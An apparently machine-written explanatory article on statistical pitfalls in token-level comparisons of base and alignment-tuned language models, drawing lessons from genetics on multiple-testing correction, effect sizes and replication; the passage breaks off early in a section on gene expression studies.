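# Locating the effects of alignment training in a token sequence: false positives, effect sizes and replication

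## Measuring what fine-tuning changes at a single token

Developers first train a language model to continue text from a very large collection. In a later stage, usually called alignment training, they train it to answer questions, decline some requests and write like an assistant. Token-level analysis compares the model before and after that stage, one token (a small unit of text) at a time, to find which words and which places in a response the training changed. From such comparisons, researchers have concluded that alignment training mostly alters style, that it most strongly affects the opening words of a response, and that reinforcement learning on mathematics leaves most tokens almost unchanged.

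Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can cover hundreds of thousands of token positions. Some will look changed by chance, some because of hardware rounding, and some because any further training would have had an effect there. Geneticists faced the same problem when they began testing very many genes at once, and they came to rely on correction for the number of tests, minimum effect sizes and replication. Applying these safeguards to language models requires stating clearly what a comparison measures and which part of it is random.

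### Tokens, models and kinds of training

A token is an item in a model's vocabulary, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process, as *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes for Meta's Llama-2 models. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token.

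The base model is the model before the training under study, and the tuned model is the model after it. One kind of training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to reproduce example answers that people or another model wrote. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to human judgements of which answer is better, then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) groups these two stages as alignment tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), studied in *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026), rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as the result of a mathematics problem. Safety training applies the same techniques to harmful requests.

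To compare two models, a researcher runs the same response, called the reference text, through both. At every position, each model gives a probability distribution over the next token, and any measured difference between the two distributions is called a shift. A thousand responses of 200 tokens each yield 200,000 positions. The method requires both models to split text into tokens in the same way, which a base model and its tuned version normally do. When the tokenizers differ, positions no longer correspond one to one, so *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) matches groups of tokens between the boundaries that both tokenizers share.

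### Four measures of a shift

The simplest measure concerns one token $v$ at one position, and is the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models:

$$\Delta(v) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(v) - \log p_{\text{base}}(v)$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A difference of 0.69 nats means that training doubled the token's probability.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages these differences over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by its probability under the tuned model:

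$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{base}) = \sum_v p_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,\Delta(v)$$

The KL divergence KL(tuned‖base) is zero when the two models' next-token distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Reversing the direction generally gives a different number, because KL(base‖tuned) weights the log probability ratios by the base model's probabilities instead of the tuned model's.

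The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares each model with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac12(p_{\text{base}} + p_{\text{tuned}})$:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{base}\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,M)$$

*Sparse but Critical* gives three reasons for preferring Jensen-Shannon divergence to KL divergence. It is symmetric. It stays between 0 and log 2 (about 0.69 nats), so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other allows, which happens whenever memory limits or sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens.

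Base rank is the rank of the tuned model's top token when tokens are ordered by their probability under the base model. A base rank of 1 means that both models have the same top token. The measure depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their values. Lin and colleagues used it to classify positions as unshifted, marginal or shifted.

These measures can disagree badly. The table shows two invented positions, with tiny vocabularies so that the arithmetic stays visible.

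| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base probabilities | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 |
| Tuned probabilities | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Base rank of the tuned model's top token | 2 | 1 |
| Log-probability difference of that token | +0.41 | −0.49 |
| KL(tuned‖base), nats | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| KL(base‖tuned), nats | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| JS divergence, nats | 0.012 | 0.093 |

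For Position 1, the KL divergence is 0.40 log(0.40/0.50) + 0.45 log(0.45/0.30) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.20), or −0.089 + 0.182 − 0.043 = 0.050. For Position 2, the terms −0.271, +0.759, 0 and +0.014 add up to 0.502. So Position 1, where the top token changed, has a tenth of the KL divergence of Position 2, where the top token stayed the same.

Both measures are valid. Under greedy decoding, only Position 1 produces a different word. Under random sampling, the bigger change is at Position 2, where the second token is drawn 40 times in 100 instead of 6. Base rank is most sensitive where the base model was uncertain, because a small change there is enough to reorder the leading tokens. This is consistent with *Nudging* (2024), which reports that in three pairs of base and aligned models, the top tokens differ more often when the base model is less certain. A list of changed positions selected by rank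 will therefore over-represent places where the base model was uncertain, whatever the content of the training.

Researchers must also choose a threshold. *Sparse but Critical* divides positions into low and high divergence at a JS value of 0.1, so Position 2, at 0.093, would fall just inside the low group. But by default the paper computes JS after top-p truncation, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p. With p at 0.9, the base model at Position 2 keeps one token and the tuned model keeps two. After rescaling, JS rises to 0.17, which moves the position to the high group, and KL(tuned‖base) becomes infinite. The Qwen team found that few positions changed under any of the truncation settings it tested, which supports the overall result but is weaker evidence about any one position. A researcher who chooses the measure, threshold and truncation after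 seeing the results can change whether many positions count as high divergence.

### From single positions to whole responses

KL divergence has one property that the other measures lack. Summed along a response in the right way, it gives the divergence between the two models' distributions over entire responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{response}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{tuned}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

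Here $y_{<t}$ is the response before position $t$, and the expectation runs over responses sampled from the tuned model. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives the derivation line by line. The probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log-ratio between the two models is a sum with one term per position. Averaging a term over the possible next tokens, with the prefix held fixed, gives the KL divergence at that prefix. Averaging over prefixes in proportion to how often the tuned model generates them gives the formula.

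Suppose a response has two tokens. The base model opens with "Yes" 90% of the time and "However" 10% of the time, while the tuned model opens with "Yes" 20% of the time and "However" 80% of the time. The KL divergence at the first position is then 1.363 nats. Suppose the divergence at the second position is 0.02 nats after "Yes" and 1.00 nats after "However". Averaged over the tuned model's own responses, the second position contributes 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 1.00 = 0.804 nats, and the total for the response is 2.167 nats.

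Because of the chain rule, it is meaningful to speak of the share of the total shift that falls on, say, the first five tokens, but only for KL and only on text that the tuned model sampled. Per-position JS values do not add up to the JS of whole responses. For example, 200 positions at 0.01 nats would sum to 2 nats, but the maximum JS is 0.69 nats. Greedy responses, such as those Lin and colleagues used, do not meet the sampling condition because they are not random draws. Reversing the direction of KL at each position does not give the reverse KL for whole responses, which needs text sampled from the other model, as Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

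### The choice of reference text

In the two-token example, the second position contributed 0.80 nats on the tuned model's text. On the base model's text, which mostly opens with "Yes", the same position averages 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.12 nats. The almost sevenfold difference comes only from which model generated the text, since the models compared and the measure are the same.

The sign of an effect can depend on which model wrote the text. In text sampled from the tuned model, the average log-probability difference of the sampled tokens equals KL(tuned‖base), which is never negative. In text sampled from the base model, it equals minus KL(base‖tuned), which is never positive. At Position 2 in the table, these averages are +0.50 and −0.32. So if the tuned model wrote a set of responses, a finding that training "raised the probability" of their words is close to automatic.

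Tuned text also has a subtler effect, because it gives the base model a prefix that the model would seldom have produced. Lin and colleagues observed that an untuned model, given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", goes on to write a fluent answer. They also note that without such an opening, a base model often repeats the question or invents further ones. Those failures never appear along a tuned response, because the prefix has already begun an answer. Agreement at later positions therefore shows only that the base model can continue an assistant's answer, not that it would have given one.

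Text from a third party, such as a fixed dataset of answers, favours neither model but may be unrepresentative of both. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) bounds the resulting error for alignment audits. If a loss never exceeds $L_{\max}$, its average on the model's own text and its average on the dataset differ by at most $2L_{\max}$ times the total variation distance between the two sources of text, a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two sources rarely overlap much on responses of appreciable length, and at a distance near 1 the bound is too loose to be useful. Reweighting can in principle correct the error. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) gives the formula for text from a slightly older version of a model, which multiplies each response's contribution by the ratio of its probabilities under the new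 and the old version. That ratio is a product with one factor per token, so over hundreds of tokens, and between models that differ by more than a few training steps, a handful of responses can receive nearly all the weight. It is more practical to state who wrote the reference text and repeat the comparison on the other model's text.

### What is random in a comparison

At a fixed prefix, both models output their full next-token distributions, so a KL divergence of, say, 0.05 nats is calculated directly and has no sampling error of its own. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that when the answer is a single token, scoring a model by its next-token probabilities removes the part of the variance that comes from sampling answers. In Miller's worked example, that part is two thirds of the total.

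The calculation is not perfectly repeatable. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts through four models on several kinds of chip, each time alongside a different random set of other prompts. They compared the token probabilities up to the point where the outputs diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, and those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this variation to servers that process requests in batches, where the batch size can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this. The variation is part of the noise floor, the shift that a comparison shows when nothing of interest differs.

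Apart from rounding, the uncertainty sits in three places: the prompts, the sampled texts and the training runs.

The prompts are a sample of those a researcher might have used. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the resulting uncertainty data noise. In its example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models answer with no randomness, another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each model's number correct has a standard deviation of about 5.

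The same prompt leads to a different response each time, and so to different prefixes. Wang calls this variation prediction noise. Amini and colleagues measured how much of it remains when the calculation at each position is exact. They tuned GPT-2, a small early model, to write positive film reviews, and estimated the divergence between the base and tuned models at 6.76 over 512 prompts. With one sampled response per prompt, the estimate's standard deviation was 0.16 when they used only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, and 0.11 when they computed the full KL divergence at every position. The remaining variation came from the sampled text.

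Training with the same recipe but a different random seed or data order produces a different model, and few studies examine this variation. *Signal and Noise* (2025) says that measuring it takes too much compute for large models. It instead uses the variation between successive checkpoints of one run, having found that benchmarks with more of one kind of variation tend to have more of the other. This substitute is reasonable for benchmark scores, but it may not work for the list of tokens that a training run changed.

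A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated null hypothesis (that there is no effect) is true. It assumes some source of random variation, so anyone reporting one has to state which of these three sources it covers. For the token type "However" (all occurrences of that vocabulary item), a small p-value across prompts means that the shift would probably also appear on new prompts of the same kind in these two models. It doesn't show whether a second training run with the same recipe would produce the shift, because one tuned model is a sample of one training run, however many token positions are measured.

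At a single position after a single prefix, the null hypothesis of "no difference at all" is hardly worth testing. Training changes the weights, which changes nearly every probability a little, so the null is false almost everywhere. A useful p-value for a position has to come from comparing the observed shift with shifts that arise for uninteresting reasons.

Positions in the same response are not independent observations, because they share a prompt and a prefix. Miller found a similar problem on a reading-comprehension test in which several questions share a passage. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once the calculation accounted for the grouping. An analyst who treats 200,000 positions from 1,000 prompts as independent can make the same mistake and get p-values that are too small.

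### Correcting for many tests

Suppose a researcher has a valid p-value for each of 200,000 positions and the null hypothesis is true at all of them. About 5% of the p-values will fall below 0.05, so about 10,000 positions will look changed. A word cloud of those positions would not reveal that they are all false positives. If training did change 2,000 of the positions and the test detects all of them, the other 198,000 will still produce about 9,900 false positives, so about 83% of the reported positions will be wrong.

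Corrections for multiple testing usually aim to control one of two error rates. The first, the family-wise error rate, is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. With ten independent tests at 0.05 and no real effects, it is about 40%. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below a chosen level α by counting a test as significant only if its p-value is below α/m, where m is the number of tests. This works even when the tests depend on one another. With α = 0.05 and 200,000 positions, the threshold is 0.00000025, and many real but modest effects will miss it.

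Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. This is the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of results declared positive and V is the number of those that are false. V/R is counted as zero when R is zero. At an FDR of 5%, on average one in twenty reported positions may be wrong, which is often tolerable when the list is a starting point for further work. If every null hypothesis is true, every positive is false and the FDR equals the family-wise error rate. Otherwise the FDR is the same or lower, so controlling it can detect more effects.

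Their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with (i/m) × α. It finds the largest i for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, and declares that result and all smaller p-values positive. Here it is on ten p-values at level 0.05:

| i | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Below 0.05 | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni (0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
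| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.015 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.020 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.025 | no | no | no |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.030 | no | no | no |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.035 | no | no | no |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.040 | no | no | no |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.045 | no | no | no |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.050 | no | no | no |

Four results pass without correction, two pass Benjamini-Hochberg and one passes Bonferroni. Because Benjamini-Hochberg accepts every result up to the largest i that meets its threshold, a result can pass even if it misses its own threshold. If the third and fourth p-values had been 0.016 and 0.019, both would have passed, because the fourth would have met its threshold of 0.020, even though the third would have missed its threshold of 0.015. Many programs instead print adjusted p-values, which are calculated by multiplying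 each p-value by m/i, as *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* explains. The second value becomes 0.008 × 10/2 = 0.040 and passes at 0.05, while the third becomes 0.080 and fails.

The choice of method can determine whether an important finding counts as significant. Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients, with 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. Nine p-values were below 0.05. Three results remained significant under Bonferroni and four under their procedure. The fourth was the reduction in hospital deaths, one of the trial's main conclusions.

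Their proof covers independent tests, and *Bon-EV*, which later proposed a refined procedure, notes that the guarantee extends to positively correlated ones. Positions in the same response may well be correlated, but not always positively, since a token that training makes more likely early on can make a similar one less likely later. The procedure also relies on valid p-values. If they are too small because the analyst ignored the grouping by prompt, the corrected list can still contain too many false positives.

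Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested which kinds of prompt edit are associated with better or worse accuracy on five groups of tasks. They rightly accounted for dependence between results before correcting for multiple testing. They obtained p-values by resampling whole blocks of related data, which kept results from the same dataset and model together, and then applied Benjamini-Hochberg across all 60 tests. Eleven p-values were below 0.05, where chance alone would give about three, and two tests remained significant after the correction. Gong and Wen presented those two as confirmed and labelled the remaining patterns exploratory.

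## How genetics stopped reporting false gene associations

Human geneticists spent years publishing results that larger studies could not reproduce. An association study compares the DNA of people who have a disease (cases) with that of people who do not (controls). It looks for places where people's DNA differs (variants) and one version is more common among cases than controls. Geneticists usually give the strength of an association as an odds ratio, the odds of finding that version among cases divided by the odds among controls. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

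### The candidate-gene years

Reading DNA was expensive in the 1990s, so researchers studied a few "candidate" genes whose biology seemed relevant. For depression, the favourite was a gene involved in transporting serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain.

Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues (2002), in *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies*, counted more than 600 reported associations between common variants and diseases. Of the 166 studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently. According to *Genetics in psychiatry*, "consistently" meant a positive result in at least 75% of follow-up studies. The best-confirmed associations include the one between the APOE gene and Alzheimer's disease.

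Well over half of the other 160 associations were found again at least once. This is weak evidence that they are real, because five follow-up tests of a nonexistent effect have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. But some of the effects were probably real. When geneticists later pooled 301 studies of 25 associations, the follow-up data supported eight. The two psychiatric associations among the eight had odds ratios of only 1.12 and 1.07.

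Research on depression shows how long false gene associations can last in the literature. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links to depression by 2013. Pooled analyses covered 26 of these, and seven had a p-value below 0.05, including the serotonin transporter gene (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.007, 39 studies).

In 2019, geneticists retested the best-known variants in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. The serotonin transporter variant's smallest p-value across seven measures of depression was 0.138. Among 16 variants and up to eight measures, one result passed a threshold of 0.05/16, a difference of 1.7% in a symptom score. With more than 120 tests, chance alone would produce about 0.4 such results. As a group, the candidate genes were no more associated with depression than other genes were. In simulations, the large sample would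 still have detected effects of the size that small studies can detect, even if half the diagnoses had been decided by coin toss. This counts against the argument, made by defenders of the older findings, that large studies measure depression too crudely.

The false associations had several causes. The samples were far too small, with a median of 345 people in a review of 103 studies of candidate genes combined with life circumstances. The strongest single variant in a later genome-wide study of depression has an odds ratio of 1.044, and a study would need about 34,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even at a significance threshold of 0.05. Researchers could also make many choices after seeing the data. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* describes modest samples combined with flexible analysis, such as a choice among several outcomes. Significant results were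 also easier to publish. In the same 103 studies, 96% of new findings were significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate earlier findings were. Pooling published studies cannot correct for unpublished results, which may explain how 39 studies could agree on an effect that later disappeared.

Teams that tested only one variant also saw no reason to correct for multiple testing, although the field as a whole was testing hundreds. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, take the extreme case of a researcher who tests one variant, chosen at random, and gets a p-value of 0.05. With only one test, there is nothing to correct for, but it would still be absurd to believe the result, because very few variants affect the disease.

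An analyst who studies only "However" or "sorry", because they seem typical of an assistant, is using the equivalent of a candidate-gene design. Geneticists had the partial excuse that measuring more genes was expensive. A token comparison gives results for every position at once, so there is little excuse for reporting only a few.

### A threshold for the whole genome

By the mid-2000s, DNA chips could read hundreds of thousands of variants per person. Researchers could now test every measured variant in a genome-wide association study instead of guessing which genes mattered. The field settled on a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

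Dudbridge and Gusnanto trace the number to a 1996 proposal that predates the technology. The proposal assumed 100,000 genes, five variants in each and a separate test for each of a variant's two versions. Those assumptions are obsolete, but later estimates from real data were close to the same figure.

Such an estimate is difficult because the tests are not independent. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, a correlation geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. According to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics*, adjacent variants in a well-chosen set of a million have a correlation above 0.95. Testing two variants that almost always occur together carries little more risk of a false positive than testing one, so a Bonferroni correction that counted both would be stricter than necessary.

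Dudbridge and Gusnanto estimated the effective number of tests by permutation. They took 2,989 British people from two control groups, labelled a random half "cases" and the rest "controls", and tested 359,491 variants. Because the labels were random, every positive result was false. They recorded the smallest p-values and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. In 5% of the repetitions, the smallest p-value was below about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, so that threshold would limit the family-wise error rate to 5%. The threshold corresponded to 227,838 independent tests. They then extrapolated to a chip that measured every common variant and estimated 693,138 tests.

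*Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies* (2008) estimated the number of independent tests at about a million in Europeans and twice that in Africans. *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error* adjusted for linkage and calculated a much looser threshold.

| Estimate | Effective number of tests | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
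| Proposal from 1996 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies*, Europeans | about 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The same, Africans | about 2,000,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Dudbridge and Gusnanto, all common variants | 693,138 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Establishing an adjusted p-value threshold to control the family-wide type 1 error*, Europeans | about 164,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

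Dudbridge and Gusnanto also tried a shortcut, a formula that calculates the effective number of tests directly from the correlations between variants. It gave 33,279, while permutation gave 227,838, so a threshold based on the formula would have let through far too many false positives.

Nobody knows the effective number of tests in a token comparison. For token types, a researcher could estimate it by repeatedly swapping the labels "base" and "tuned" at random, keeping each prompt's tokens together, and recording the most extreme result from each round. This requires text that neither model wrote, because each model on average assigns a higher log-probability to its own text than the other model does. The estimate would also not carry over to other studies as the genetic one does. All studies of a human population examine much the same genome, but the set of tokens changes with the prompts,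 the tokenizer and the models.

### The Wellcome Trust study

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium (2007), in *Genome-wide association study of 14,000 cases of seven common diseases*, studied seven diseases in Britain, comparing about 2,000 patients who had each disease against a shared group of about 3,000 controls. It found 24 independent associations with p-values below 5 × 10⁻⁷, nine of them in Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel.

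That threshold is ten times looser than 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the consortium derived it from the odds that a positive result is true. It assumed a million independent regions, ten of which affect the disease, and a 50% chance of detecting each one:

$$\text{odds that a positive is true} = \frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{0.5}{5 \times 10^{-7}} = 10$$

So there would be ten true positives for every false one. With a threshold of 0.05, the same formula gives one true positive for every 10,000 false ones. When Dudbridge and Gusnanto wrote, 10 of the first 11 attempts to replicate the study's associations had succeeded, close to what the formula predicts. They note that geneticists considered this a success despite one apparent false positive, whereas strict control of the family-wise error rate aims to prevent even one.

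The same reasoning applies to tokens, but it requires an estimate of how common real effects are. Geneticists had some basis for guessing that about ten regions in a million matter for a disease, though the guess later proved far too low. No comparable estimate exists for the share of token types that a given kind of alignment training affects.

### What counts as a replication

Passing a strict threshold rules out chance but not a fault in the data. If a laboratory processes the samples of cases and controls differently, for example, the error can produce a minuscule p-value. In the year of the Wellcome Trust study, a working group of two US institutes, the National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, set out what a second study must show. It should

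- use new data, preferably not half of a sample that someone has split in two;
- be large enough to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect;
- examine the same or a very similar trait in a similar population;
- find an effect of similar size in the same direction, at the same variant or one almost perfectly correlated with it;
- reach significance first with the statistical model of the original study.

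When possible, a combined analysis of both studies should also give a smaller p-value than the first study alone.

The requirement to test the same variant guards against chance confirmations. If an association with any variant in a gene counts as confirmation, each new study has dozens of chances to succeed by luck. For example, researchers had linked a gene called DTNBP1 to schizophrenia in Irish families, and other European teams then reported confirming the link, but the studies implicated different versions of the gene.

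A second study does not need the genome-wide threshold, because it tests only a short list of associations. For 24 associations, a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/24, or about 0.002, is enough. Genetics and Human Agency's *Statistical and Structural Replication* accepts this logic but points out that such a test shows only that the association is not zero.

Genome-wide studies soon had a better record than candidate-gene studies. Pearson and Manolio (2008), in *How to Interpret a Genome-wide Association Study*, counted nearly 100 replicated regions for as many as 40 diseases. Still, *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argued that the results of even large, well-designed genome-wide studies would be very hard to replicate. This objection has a valid point about sample size, since a failed replication is informative only if the second study could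 have detected the effect. The geneticists who re-examined the depression genes in 2019 also took the 16 strongest results from a genome-wide study of depression and tested them in a separate sample, where three replicated. The effects were so small that even this large sample had a median chance of 14% of detecting each one, and between two and seven were expected to replicate.

Replicating an effect on a token type such as "However" means finding a similar shift in the same direction on new prompts, using the same measure and the same kind of reference text. Testing new people is enough to replicate a genetic association, but a claim about a training method also needs a second training run.

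### Why a hit marks a region and not a cause

Linkage disequilibrium also makes true associations harder to interpret. Suppose that variant A affects a disease and that its estimated effect is 6.0 standard errors from zero (a z-score of 6.0). Variant B has no effect on the disease, but its correlation with A is 0.95, so its expected z-score is 0.95 × 6.0 = 5.7. Both variants pass the genome-wide threshold, a z-score of about 5.45, and both will replicate.

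An association shows that something in the region, or something correlated with the region's variants, affects the trait. More than 80% of the associations from genome-wide studies lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins, according to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics*, so it is often unclear even which gene is involved. The 2007 working group called a replicated association only the beginning of the search for the causal variant.

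Fine-mapping narrows the search by comparing how well each variant in a region explains the data. If exactly one of A and B has an effect, and both were equally plausible beforehand, the data favour A by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{6.0^2 - 5.7^2}{2}\right) = 5.8$$

This gives A a probability of 85%. If the correlation were 0.99, B's expected z-score would be 5.94 and A's probability would fall to 59%. With many variants, the usual result is a list that contains the causal one with, say, 95% probability, provided the study measured that variant. Data from people of different ancestry can shorten the list, because variants that always occur together in one population may occur separately in another.

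Researchers sometimes find the specific genetic change behind an association. Genome-wide data linked age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, to the complement factor H gene. *Genetics of Common Polygenic Ischaemic Stroke* reports that researchers traced the effect to the substitution of a single amino acid, a building block of proteins.

Shifts at neighbouring tokens are correlated, as neighbouring genetic variants are, so a cluster of changed positions may reflect one underlying change, such as a decision to refuse. But each token is influenced only by the tokens before it. Researchers can also replace an early token and run both models again, an experiment that geneticists can't perform on people.

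### Population stratification and the inflation factor

A false association can also come from differences in ancestry between cases and controls. Suppose one version of a variant makes up 60% of the copies in population X and 40% in population Y, and has no effect on the disease. A study recruits 1,000 cases, 600 from X and 400 from Y, and 1,000 controls, 400 from X and 600 from Y. Everyone carries two copies of the variant, so each group has 2,000 copies.

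| | Copies of this version | Share of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,040 | 52% |
| Controls | 960 | 48% |

The odds ratio is 1.17 and the p-value is 0.011, although cases and controls do not differ within either population. Geneticists call this population stratification. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because the false difference stays at four percentage points while the standard error shrinks.

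In 1999, Devlin and Roeder proposed a way to detect the problem from the study's own data. Stratification affects variants all over the genome, so it raises the test statistics in general. If no variant has an effect and the test works properly, the median of the usual chi-squared statistic (the square of the z-score) is 0.455. The inflation factor, lambda (λ), compares the observed median with this value:

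$$\lambda = \frac{\text{median of the observed statistics}}{0.455}$$

For example, a median of 0.546 gives a λ of 1.2. The correction divides every statistic by λ. A variant with a statistic of 30 has a p-value of 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ and passes the genome-wide threshold. Dividing by 1.2 lowers its statistic to 25 and raises its p-value to 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so it no longer passes.

Dividing every test statistic by the same λ is imprecise, because variants whose frequency differs most between populations need the largest correction. Geneticists therefore also estimate each person's ancestry from the DNA data and adjust for it in the test. The calculation of λ also relies on most variants having no effect. If very many variants have small real effects, the median test statistic rises in a large sample even without stratification, and dividing by λ removes true signal.

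In a token comparison, the counterpart of stratification is any difference between the two models' conditions other than training, such as a chat template that only one model receives. However, λ cannot be applied directly, because training slightly changes nearly every probability, so the median shift measures the general effect of training as well as any bias.

### The winner's curse

A strict threshold also inflates the estimated size of the effects that pass it. Suppose that a variant has a true odds ratio of 1.10, that its two versions are equally common, and that a study has 6,400 cases and 6,400 controls. Random variation in the sample moves the estimate up or down. The estimated odds ratio must be at least 1.146 to pass the genome-wide threshold, so the study can detect this variant only by overestimating its effect.

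| Cases (and as many controls) | Chance of passing | Average odds ratio among estimates that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 | 5% | 1.16 |
| 25,600 | 98% | 1.10 |

The winner's curse is the bias that arises when a significance threshold favors estimates that chance has inflated. The 2007 working group observed that estimates tend to decline as replication studies accumulate. The bias nearly disappears in the larger study because almost every estimate passes the threshold, whether or not chance inflated it.

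The inflated estimate can also lead a team to make its replication too small. If the team assumes an odds ratio of 1.16, it would calculate that about 1,460 cases and as many controls give an 80% chance of detecting the association at a significance threshold of 0.05. With the true odds ratio of 1.10, the chance is 44%, so the replication would fail more often than not even though the association is real.

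A list of the "most changed" tokens has the same bias if the reported shifts are measured on the same data used to select the tokens. Measuring the shifts again on new prompts removes much of this bias, and new prompts cost far less than recruiting new patients. It doesn't remove the part that comes from the training run, since a token may be at the top of the list because of that run's random seed.

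### When most of the genome is associated

These methods worked so well that they exposed a limit of significance testing. As samples grew, the number of associated regions kept rising. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) observe in *An expanded view of complex traits* that the associations for a disease are spread across most of the genome, including near many genes with no obvious connection to the disease, although one would expect the variants behind it to cluster in a few biological pathways.

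Pritchard (2018) notes in *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits* that the 108 regions past the genome-wide threshold for schizophrenia account for only about 10% of the explained variance. He and his colleagues estimated that about half of all single-letter variants have some association with the disease, though many of these are only correlated with a neighbouring variant that causes it.

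Boyle and colleagues explain the pattern with their omnigenic model. Genes regulate one another through dense networks, so a change in any gene active in the relevant cells can slightly affect the smaller set of "core" genes that act on the disease directly. If they are right, a complete list of associated genes would include nearly every gene active in those cells and would be little help in explaining how the disease works.

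Whether a variant passes the threshold then depends largely on sample size. A variant with an odds ratio of 1.01, at the same frequency as in the winner's curse example, would need about 1.2 million cases and as many controls to have an even chance of passing, though its effect might be too small to matter. Correcting for multiple tests does not solve this problem, because the correction guards against false associations and this one is real.

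Token comparisons reach this limit much sooner than genetic studies do, since even training that targets refusals slightly changes the probabilities of commas. Researchers can easily add prompts, and with enough of them almost every token type will differ significantly between the base and tuned models. The omnigenic model distinguishes core genes from the rest, but token analysis has no accepted way to identify "core" tokens. A list of significant tokens is therefore of little use unless it also gives the size of each shift.

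## How gene expression studies set minimum effects and count replicates

Researchers who study gene expression had to decide early on how large a change must be to matter. A gene is expressed when the cell copies it into RNA, and the amount of RNA shows how active the gene is. Researchers measure the RNA of thousands of genes at once in two conditions, often with only two or three samples of each. RNA sequencing has largely replaced microarrays, the chips that became common for this in the late 1990s. Researchers usually measure an effect by the fold change, the ratio of a gene's average expression in the two conditions.

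Gene expression studies are a closer parallel to token comparisons than disease genetics is. Genes correspond to token types, the two conditions to the base and tuned models, and the log fold change to the log-probability difference.

### Why lists of changed genes disagreed

The lists of changed genes from early microarray studies were hard to reproduce. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* (Shi, Jones and colleagues, 2008) cites two stem cell studies that used the same brand of microarray and a similar design. Each study found about 200 genes, and six were on both lists.

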